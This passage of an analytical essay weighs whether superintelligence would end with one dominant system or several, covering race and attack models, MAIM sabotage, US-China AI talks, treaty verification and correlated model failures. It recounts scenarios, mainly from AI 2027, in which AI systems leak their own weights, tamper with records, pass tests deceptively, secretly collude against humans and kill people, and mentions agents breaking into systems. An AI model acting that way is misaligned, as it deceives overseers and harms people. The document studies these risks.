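Takeoff time cancels out only because the model gives both AGIs the same takeoff time. If the lag is 40 days and each takeoff takes 90, the leader can attack on day 120, before its rival is ready on day 140, so only the leader survives. But if the rival copies some of the leader's methods and takes off in 60 days, it is ready on day 110 and both survive. The leader could also lose its advantage by spending an extra month making sure that its AI was aligned.

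Takeoff *speed* can matter even if takeoff time cancels out. An AGI that is already superintelligent when it finishes its takeoff would presumably need less time to plan an attack. If the attack time falls from 30 days to 3 while the lag stays at 15, the leader wins. A faster takeoff might also shorten the lag, but part of the lag may come from events that AI doesn't speed up, such as a government approving a budget or a supplier delivering chips.

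The assumption that every attack either certainly works or certainly fails matters even more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that without it, the shape of the takeoff affects the outcome, as Bostrom thought. One common alternative in the economics of conflict makes the leader's chance of winning depend on the two sides' strengths, *C*₁ and *C*₂:

chance of winning = *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

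A larger *m* makes a given difference in strength have more effect on the chance of winning. If *m* is 2 and strength equals quality in the earlier table, a leader with a two-month lead has a 58 percent chance of winning in month 12. That rises to 90 percent by month 23 and 99.8 percent just before month 24. Under steady growth it would have stayed at 56 percent. The lead is two months in every case, so these differences come from the shape of the growth curve.

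If there are more than two systems, the leader has to beat every rival to be the only one left. If it has a 92 percent chance against each of ten rivals, and the results are independent, it has a 43 percent chance of beating all ten. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because rivals that use the same software share the same flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that different designs force the attacker to plan different attacks. They also expect an AGI to be more cautious if it doesn't know whether it is first, since an attack would leave it undefended against an older rival it hadn't noticed.

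The nuclear monopoly fits the model well. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. If America had needed five years from its first test to build enough bombs and bombers for a decisive attack, it would have been ready 11 months after the Soviet test. The monopoly would then have ended with two nuclear powers, unless the Soviet Union had needed at least those 11 months to build a working deterrent. So if attacks take a long time to prepare, even a long lag doesn't settle whether only one actor will remain.

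The model also leaves out most of what governments could do. They could disconnect a dangerous AGI before it finished its takeoff. They could also use weaker AI to strengthen their computer systems in advance, which would give every later AGI a head start on its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't apply their model to conflicts between AGIs and humans, which they think would look more like conventional wars. They also don't let the two AGIs reach an agreement, because they doubt that the leader would keep it.

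### Leads and research speed today

The race between AI companies is currently close. Epoch AI counts 17 changes in which model leads, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. It puts the best openly available models about four months behind the best closed ones. Bostrom found gaps of a few months to a few years in past technological races, so AI is at the short end of that range.

We can convert these times into rough differences in capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the leader has about 1.4 times as much as a project seven weeks behind and about 2.2 times as much as one four months behind. Neither lead seems large enough to put the leader on course to dominate the world.

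If effective compute grew by ten factors of ten a year instead of one, the same lags would be worth far more.

| Lag | Gap at today's rate | Gap if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.4 times | 22 times |
| Four months | 2.2 times | 2,200 times |

The right-hand column assumes that the lags stay the same length. If they also shrank tenfold, to about five days and twelve days, the gaps would be the same as they are now. Kokotajlo's correction gives a reason to expect the lags to shrink somewhat when most progress is shared. So we can't tell from today's short lags alone whether a rapid takeoff would produce one winner. We would also need to know whether the leader's rivals would speed up too.

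Two things could make the lags longer. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their best work for themselves. Competitors would then lose much of the help they get now, when the leader sells access to its models and they can use, test and imitate them. The company with the most chips could also run the most AI researchers, which might add a large advantage in numbers to a small one in capability.

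The public figures may already understate the gap, because they depend on when companies release their models. The internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public at the time. If one company releases a model a month after finishing it and another waits six months, the order of release is weak evidence of who was ahead.

AI is probably already speeding up research, but by much less than Bostrom's argument requires. According to Ghaffary, Claude drives over 25 percent of Anthropic's research and development. By Amdahl's law, research would go a third faster if AI did a quarter of the work instantly. The real gain could be smaller, because people still have to check the results, or larger, because AI also does research that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code is an even less direct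 measure of speed, because the code now has to wait for human review.

The same law implies that most of the acceleration would come near the end of automation. Going from 90 to 99 percent of the work automated would raise the speed from ten times to a hundred times, so a company that reached 99 percent a few weeks before its rivals could gain more from those weeks than from all its earlier leads.

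Seven weeks is short for a war but long for a cyberattack. In the earlier example, where an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the leader wins if its rival is more than 20 days behind, so even a seven-week lag would be enough. If an attack took a year, a four-month lag would be enough only if the rival needed more than eight months to defend itself.

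## One system per state, and ways they could become one

The main alternative to a single winner is that each state ends up with a superintelligence of its own. Good's American and Russian machines were an early version of this idea. Such a world would look a little like the nuclear age, in which a handful of countries each have an arsenal. The claim rests on five assumptions:

- Only states, or companies inside them, can afford a superintelligence.
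- Each state unites its developers in one project.
- One system is enough for everything the state needs.
- Rival systems can't eliminate one another.
- The state commands its system.

If private groups could build a superintelligence cheaply, there would be more superintelligences than states. If governments couldn't command the systems they built, there might still be one per state, but the states wouldn't be in charge.

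### Which states could afford one

Most states couldn't build even today's best models. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of the computing power in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent everywhere else. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, puts the American share at 70 percent. "Each state" therefore has to mean the United States, China and perhaps a few others.

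Countries can also use chips located abroad. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing power in foreign data centres, though the American government moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few because it wanted to make its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in chipmaking, but he was defending the restrictions at the time, so this isn't a neutral estimate.

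France has Mistral, a private company that trains its own language models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories. Microsoft had planned to spend about forty times as much on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. Mistral also has American investors and uses American chips, so France would depend on other countries even if Mistral did very well.

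Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost about $1 million five years later. So perhaps only states and very large companies could build the first superintelligence, but a university might build an equally good one five years later, unless somebody stopped it.

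A state can also run a model that someone else trained. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027*, imagines an extreme case. An American AI called Agent-4, which has its own goals, leaks its weights onto the internet and offers to help the leaders of several dozen countries that fear American domination. Any government with enough chips can then run a very powerful AI, but the AI isn't loyal to any of these governments, and they are all running copies of the same one.

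### One supplier or several

Neither of the two leading countries has united its developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train their own large models in America, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others do so in China.

The best argument for merging AI projects is economies of scale. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. They sell most of their computing power to the leader, OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, having 2.5 times as much equals nearly five months of progress, far more than the seven weeks a model typically stays in the lead today. But the gain comes only once, and moving the staff and the work would use up some of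 it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the forum LessWrong, gave a more general reason in a 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Large organisations are inefficient partly because their members want different things, so managers spend a lot of effort on supervision and office politics. AIs with the same goals would avoid most of this. Dai suggests that the most efficient size for an organisation could then rise to a whole country, which would put pressure on other countries to unite their own AIs. Copies of one model don't automatically cooperate, as the cheating in the Gemini experiment showed, so the savings would depend on better training than we have now.

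Competition is one reason for a government to keep several suppliers. The lead has changed so often that a government that chose a single national supplier early would probably have chosen the wrong one. Another reason is redundancy. If the army, the tax office and the power companies all rely on one model, and somebody finds an input that makes it misbehave, they can all fail at the same time.

Separate systems can also check each other. In the AI Futures story, the government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 becomes more and more sure that Agent-4 is dangerous. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and it casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that human experts find the results ambiguous. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and the decision is easier because the country has another advanced AI.

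Governments seem to value having a choice of suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry can also keep a cheap backup by running an open model in its own data centre, though that model would be a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that thought it was about to lose a race might still merge its developers, because five months would matter more to it than having several suppliers. Otherwise, a few suppliers per country look more likely than one.

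### Who would be in command

The US government doesn't command American AI companies today. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. A government could take over a company in an emergency, but that would determine only who owned the system.

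Owners can lose control too, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. Officials would hand decisions to the system because it decided better and faster. They could check fewer and fewer of its decisions, and would eventually be in charge in name only. This is easy to believe given how much text the system could produce. A minister who reads for eight hours at 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words. The 1.2 million instances in the earlier worked example write that much in about three thousandths of a second. The minister would have to rely on summaries written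 by other instances.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition would speed this up. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and an army that kept AI out of its decisions would be outmatched. After some years, switching the AI off would be like switching off the power grid, even though nobody had seized control and each step had seemed sensible to the person who took it.

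A superintelligence's speed and volume of output don't by themselves prevent a government from controlling it. A president can't read everything that two million civil servants write, but most of them do roughly what the law requires. A superintelligence that reliably pursued its government's goals would serve it as an extremely good civil service would. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends on whether anyone can build such a system and distinguish it from one that only pretends to share those goals. A government that can't do this has no good reason to think the superintelligence is its own.

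### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival systems might coexist because neither could finish off the other in time, which is the question that the Lag-Attack-Defense model addresses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that they might coexist, or not come into existence at all, because each state would sabotage the other's attempt to get ahead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later in 2025 joined Meta to lead its superintelligence lab. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

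1. A state makes an all-out attempt to build a superintelligence and dominate the world with it.
2. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger.
3. If it keeps control, every other state is at its mercy.
4. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means to do so.
5. Each state can foresee this, so none of them makes the attempt.

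A rival would start by spying. After that, it could bribe an employee to tamper with the training data, or hack the computers so that chips fail more often and the finished model performs worse than expected. It would then move to open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or the power supply, and then to missiles. In the worst case, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a large project against all of this is nearly impossible. Putting it underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. They conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. To make that situation safer, they want governments to state clearly which actions would provoke which responses,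 build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. AI inspectors could report whether a site was keeping to its declared limits without revealing its secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same reasoning to argue against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission of the US Congress has recommended. It describes a compound in the American desert, visible from space and staffed partly by Chinese nationals, since a large share of the top researchers are Chinese. It argues that expecting China to wait quietly for such a project to succeed is absurd. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants one state to win a race openly.

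Whether MAIM would produce a stable balance is much more doubtful. A data centre training a superintelligence looks a lot like one answering customers' questions, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a real bid for dominance in any given year. A state's spies notice 90 percent of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two out of three alarms would then be false. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Inspections would help, but states would have to trust each other enough to allow them, and that trust would already solve part of the problem.

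Sabotage also does less damage than a nuclear war, which would cost the state that started it its cities. A state that loses a data centre can build another. The computer worm Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a model for covert sabotage, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 25 percent and later by 40 percent, so a year's work takes 16 months and then 20, but both sides keep racing. A country with five leading developers would also give its rival five sets of targets.

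The attacker could do more lasting damage with missiles, but would risk an ordinary war. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls MAIM "a profoundly uneasy balance" for this reason. Fewer people would die in the first strike if the data centre were remote, but a missile that hit Nevada would still be an attack on the United States.

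The threat also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Beijing can threaten Washington, but this helps only if Washington can make its companies stop. *Local detours on a narrow path*, another essay from the same forum, similarly criticizes writing on AI treaties for often treating the states that sign them as abstract players. It returns repeatedly to how China's leaders would receive the proposals. MAIM has this weakness too, because it depends on a government, its spies, its army and its AI companies acting like one careful person.

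Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to give states time to agree on inspections and shared off-switches. They don't want it to last for decades.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading states, the United States and China, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

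American officials now use "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that either country has a superintelligence. VOA, which the American government funds, calls Hugging Face an "SI platform", although it hosts ordinary AI models. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, still refers to artificial intelligence.

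The incident channel is a modest step, and it isn't ready. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. One likely trigger would be an agent breaking into websites in either country. If an incident affected systems that control nuclear weapons, the warning would need to reach both leaders quickly.

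*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russia's state news agency Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. On November 19, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never start a major military operation alone. Global Times reports that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

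Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping this promise. A general who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds has taken part in the decision, but an outsider can't see whether he thought about it. The talks also did little to slow the competition. America had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage.

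### A treaty that neither side can leave

An ordinary treaty wouldn't turn two systems into one, or even put them under a single authority, because either side could leave. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which America and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. America withdrew from it in 2002. To create a singleton in Bostrom's sense, a treaty would need an enforcer that no signatory could overrule.

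It would also need rules that both sides could check. States may be starting to agree on which systems to watch. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that South Korea's rules for advanced AI use about 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a reference point, and that a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same figure. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can then train a dangerous model with less compute.

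An appendix to *AI 2027* compares several ways to verify an agreement. Spies and satellites could look for secret training runs, but they would miss some. If both sides switched off their chips, inspectors could confirm it easily, though at an enormous cost. A less drastic method is to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Better lie detectors might also let each side question the other's officials, though the officials would dislike this.

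No method would find everything. Suppose a country hides 5 percent of its chips and its research continues at 5 percent of its previous speed. After three years it would have made about as much progress as it used to make in eight weeks, which is roughly the length of a typical lead today. A treaty could survive that for a while, but the side that was better at hiding things would keep increasing its advantage.

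### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* describes a treaty enforced by an AI system. The American and Chinese superintelligences design this system, Consensus-1, as their joint successor, and both countries replace their old systems with it. This happens in both of the scenario's endings, which differ in the American system's goals and in who knows the treaty's real terms.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
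|---|---|---|
| American system | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned with its American overseers |
| Chinese system | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Who knows the real terms | The two AIs | The two AIs and the White House |
| What happens in 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | China's government falls and America leads a world government |

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AI is misaligned. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own country to build robots and weapons very quickly. In 2029 the AIs propose peace. A new system, Consensus-1, combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs, but the public believes it will want both America and China to flourish. Inspectors watch as the countries replace their chips. Consensus-1 waits until it is certain to win, and in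 mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned AI and builds a safer series of models. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 and secretly offers to betray its Chinese overseers in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing about an attractive peace treaty. The treaty is a decoy, and its enforcement system also covertly enforces DeepCent-2's secret deal. Two years later, drones assist a bloodless coup in China.

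The Chinese government is deceived in both endings, and in the race ending the Americans are too. The inspections work in that the chips really are replaced, but they don't reveal the AIs' goals. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese run tests that Safer-4 designed to expose DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it is in charge of security at the data centres used for the tests.

Another appendix explains why neither country would need to trust the other to finish the replacement. The new chips can run only AI that obeys the treaty. If a country breaks the deal when 30 percent of its chips are new, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as all of its rival's chips. If each country starts with 100 units of computing power, the one that breaks the deal has 70 units against 130.

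This works less well if one side is much stronger. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a fivefold advantage over China. If strength is proportional to computing power and America cheats when 30 percent of its chips are new, it has 350 units against 250 and might well win. The sides become equal only when 40 percent of the American chips are new.

| Stronger side's initial advantage | Share of its chips that must be new before cheating leaves it weaker |
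|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 2 times | More than 25 percent |
| 5 times | More than 40 percent |
| 10 times | More than 45 percent |

So a weaker country would have to trust its rival in the early stages, but it would be safe from cheating by the time half of the rival's chips were new. Once most chips comply with the treaty, they would also be used to search for hidden data centres, which would make the secret 5 percent much riskier to keep.

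All of this assumes that somebody can build a superintelligence that reliably follows a treaty, and can prove to both sides that it does. The appendix says this will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence with any set of instructions, which nobody knows how to do now. It also isn't clear that Consensus-1 would be the only system left. It has no rival in the race ending. In the slowdown ending it would be a single enforcer above several systems, since its main purpose is to enforce the deal and the story later mentions Safer-4 at work in the American government and "superintelligences on both sides of the Pacific".

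### Mergers between AIs

The two AIs in *AI 2027* make a deal because a war would leave less to divide. Suppose two systems are competing for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 30, the winner would take the remaining 70, and the stronger system would have a 70 percent chance of winning. On average, fighting would give the stronger system 49 and the weaker one 21. If they instead split the 100 peacefully into 64 and 36, each gets 15 more.

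The same sums apply to states, yet states still fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they fight partly because each has a reason to bluff about its strength, and partly because neither can be sure that the other will keep a bargain once the balance of power changes. Wei Dai thinks that AIs could overcome these problems far more easily than people can. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*, another post from 2019, he suggests that two AIs could combine their goals into one weighted set and become a single agent. Neither could then break the agreement, because neither would still exist separately.

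For this to work, each AI would have to prove what its goals were before the merger. Otherwise it could claim to want twice as much as it did and bargain down from there. An AI can hand over its weights for inspection, which a government can't do with its leaders' minds. But today's models have billions of weights, and even their makers can't read them well enough to identify a hidden goal. A superintelligence might be able to read another one's weights, or it might be equally good at disguising its own. Dai's idea depends on weights being easier to read than to disguise, and nobody knows whether they are.

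The AI Futures story describes a merger that needs less proof. After a Chinese AI, Deep-1, obtains a stolen copy of Agent-4, the two form a "corporate merger". They mix hundreds of thousands of instances of both models throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can easily do without the other. Rulers once used hostages and royal marriages for a similar purpose. This dependence would weaken if either AI learned to do the other's work.

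Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Green (2019) point out in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that making one AI safe doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Their answers include "one AI" solutions, in which the first superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another. They also discuss an "AI Nanny", a global system that would watch for dangerous AI and wouldn't improve itself. If only one country built the Nanny, others might see it as conquest. They could accept it more easily if they had helped design it, could inspect it, and could be sure it would never do more than its job.

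### Convergence of values

Separate systems might also come to want the same things without agreeing to. One argument is that there are moral truths, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on them. Bostrom rejects the claim that such a mind would necessarily act on them. He thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could understand morality perfectly and still not care about it.

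Shared training data could also give the systems similar habits and opinions. American and Chinese developers use a lot of the same text, and some train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. But this wouldn't give the systems the same loyalties. If each system's highest goal is to obey its own government, the two will fight if their governments do, even though they follow the same rule.

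To rely on convergence, people would have to confirm that the systems had the same goal for the world and would keep it after years of learning separately. Good behaviour wouldn't confirm this, since DeepCent-2 behaves well in every test. Governments might not like convergence even if it were real. Beijing would find it hard to distinguish a Chinese system that had come to share its American rival's values from one that had changed sides.

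## Whether one system or many would be safer

If a treaty or merger left one superintelligence in charge, the rivalry between AIs would end, but nothing would be strong enough to stop that system if it became dangerous. Several superintelligences might restrain one another, or they might fight and kill us in the process.

### For and against a single authority

Bostrom thinks the main attraction of a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back but each has a reason not to. Suppose two countries can each test a new AI for six months or release it immediately. The table shows how good each outcome is for the first country and then for the second.

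| | Second country tests | Second country releases |
|---|---|---|
| First country tests | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| First country releases | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by releasing its AI immediately, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 points when they could have had 10. An authority could solve this by fining a country 5 points for skipping the tests. The payoff for releasing immediately would then fall from 12 to 7 if the other country tests, and from 4 to −1 if it doesn't.

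Bostrom's examples include arms races, which are costly even if no war follows, and a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone could have shared. He also thinks a singleton created in advance could stop one state or group from gaining a decisive advantage and using it to take almost everything. Finally, a singleton could change which kinds of beings do best. Without one, the beings that compete and multiply most effectively may dominate the future, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution to favour anything we value.

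Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If a single state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. Roughly three million people had left East Germany by the time its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the Wall didn't stop the rest from watching West German television. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and its people would have nowhere else to go or to compare it with. Bostrom adds that good enough surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

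This objection is weaker against a democratic world republic, whose citizens could vote out a bad government, than against a dictator or a machine. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within itself. That would help it avoid stagnation, but a bad singleton would have no reason to do it. Trying to create a singleton by force could also cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

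### The 10 percent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity then has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome if one superintelligence defeats all the others, but if a thousand survive, about a hundred of them will share those values.

The argument depends on each system's alignment being independent of the others'. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the chance of at least one ally is about 88 percent. But if either all of the systems have the same flaw or none do, the chance of at least one ally stays at 10 percent, however many systems there are.

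One ally may not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity would need a "critical mass" of them. The next table shows how the chance of having enough allies depends on how many we need. In the middle column, there is a 50 percent chance that either all 20 systems are allies or none are, and a 50 percent chance that whether each system is an ally is independent of the others.

| Aligned systems needed, out of 20 | Independent | Half and half | All share the same fate |
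|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 5% | 10% |

So the independent population gives us better odds than a single system if four or fewer aligned systems would be enough, but worse odds if we need five or more. When alignment is this unlikely, the only realistic way to get ten aligned systems is for their alignment to be correlated.

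Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority of aligned systems could still protect us, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. If the other 18 systems were split nine against nine, two aligned systems could decide which side won and demand good treatment for humans in return. But the 18 might instead agree that farmland would be more useful for data centres. If all 20 systems were equally strong, the earlier formula for conflict, with *m* set to 2, would then give our two allies about a 1 percent chance of winning.

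The comparison changes if alignment usually works. If each system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, at least half of 20 independent systems will almost certainly be aligned, whereas a single system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. However, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is misaligned. Many systems are safer if the others can contain it, as police contain most criminals, but a single system is safer if a misaligned one could release a disease that the other 19 can't stop.

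### Would they fail together?

Researchers have measured how often today's models make the same mistakes, but nobody can measure how often superintelligences would share a flaw. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would have given 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

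Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because when a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

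Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have got no interviews. With the language models, about 20 percent got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

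Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. We can convert a correlation *r* into the number of independent forecasters that a group of *n* is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and 20 would be worth only 1.3. Twenty human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 4.2 independent ones.

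Deliberately choosing different models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how different two models were by compressing their writing together, since a compression program saves more space when two texts share patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different ones, which is still above chance. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether a group of very different models is more reliable.

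Shared mistakes also make it harder for AIs to check one another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. In one case, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71 percent of questions correctly and a large Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

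All of these studies measure wrong answers rather than bad goals, and a model can get a date wrong without having a harmful goal. The nearest evidence about goals concerns the methods developers use to align their models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times, but only if they fail independently.

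Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and found that three of the cheapest share almost all of their weaknesses. These three train a model on feedback from humans, another AI, or a weaker supervisor. All three could fail if a model learns early to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Other methods have different weaknesses, but some would probably make the AI less capable or more expensive, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment.

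The 88 percent figure is therefore unreliable if the 20 systems came from companies that used similar data and methods. The 10 percent figure is probably too pessimistic, since even instances of the same Gemini model reacted differently when they noticed cheating. Something like the middle column of the table seems more reasonable, though nobody knows how much weight to give each half. A government that wanted more independent systems would have to pay for ones trained in different ways, because adding another company's system wouldn't help much if it was trained the same way.

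People would also have to know which systems to trust. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The test had an answer key to show which model to believe, but we would have no such key if one superintelligence out of 20 warned us that the other 19 were lying.

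### War and competition

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the risk of war as the main reason to prefer a single system, since humans could die in a war between systems even if many of them are aligned. We take the risk of a single system once, but the risk of war between rival systems recurs every year. Suppose a world of 20 systems starts with an 88 percent chance of going well and then has a 2 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After about 108 years, its chance of having gone well so far falls to 10 percent, the same as for the single system. If the annual risk is 0.1 percent, this takes more than 2,000 years. Their preference for many systems therefore depends on persistent conflict being rare.

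The number of independent actors matters too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, considers superintelligences that obey their human owners and concludes that we could perhaps survive a handful of them controlled by a few governments. If each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.5 percent with five owners and over 99 percent with 5,000. Another post, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, argues for spreading AI more widely but accepts that dangerous biotechnology might spread with it. Adding systems raises both the chance of having an ally and the chance of a disaster, so neither chance alone settles which world is safer.

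Competition can harm people without any violence. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year. The other spends some of its income on looking after humans, so its resources grow by 90 percent a year. After 50 years, the second AI's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to 7 percent. It could avoid this by reinvesting everything now and helping people later, but people need food in the meantime, and if the competition doesn't end, the AI may never start helping.

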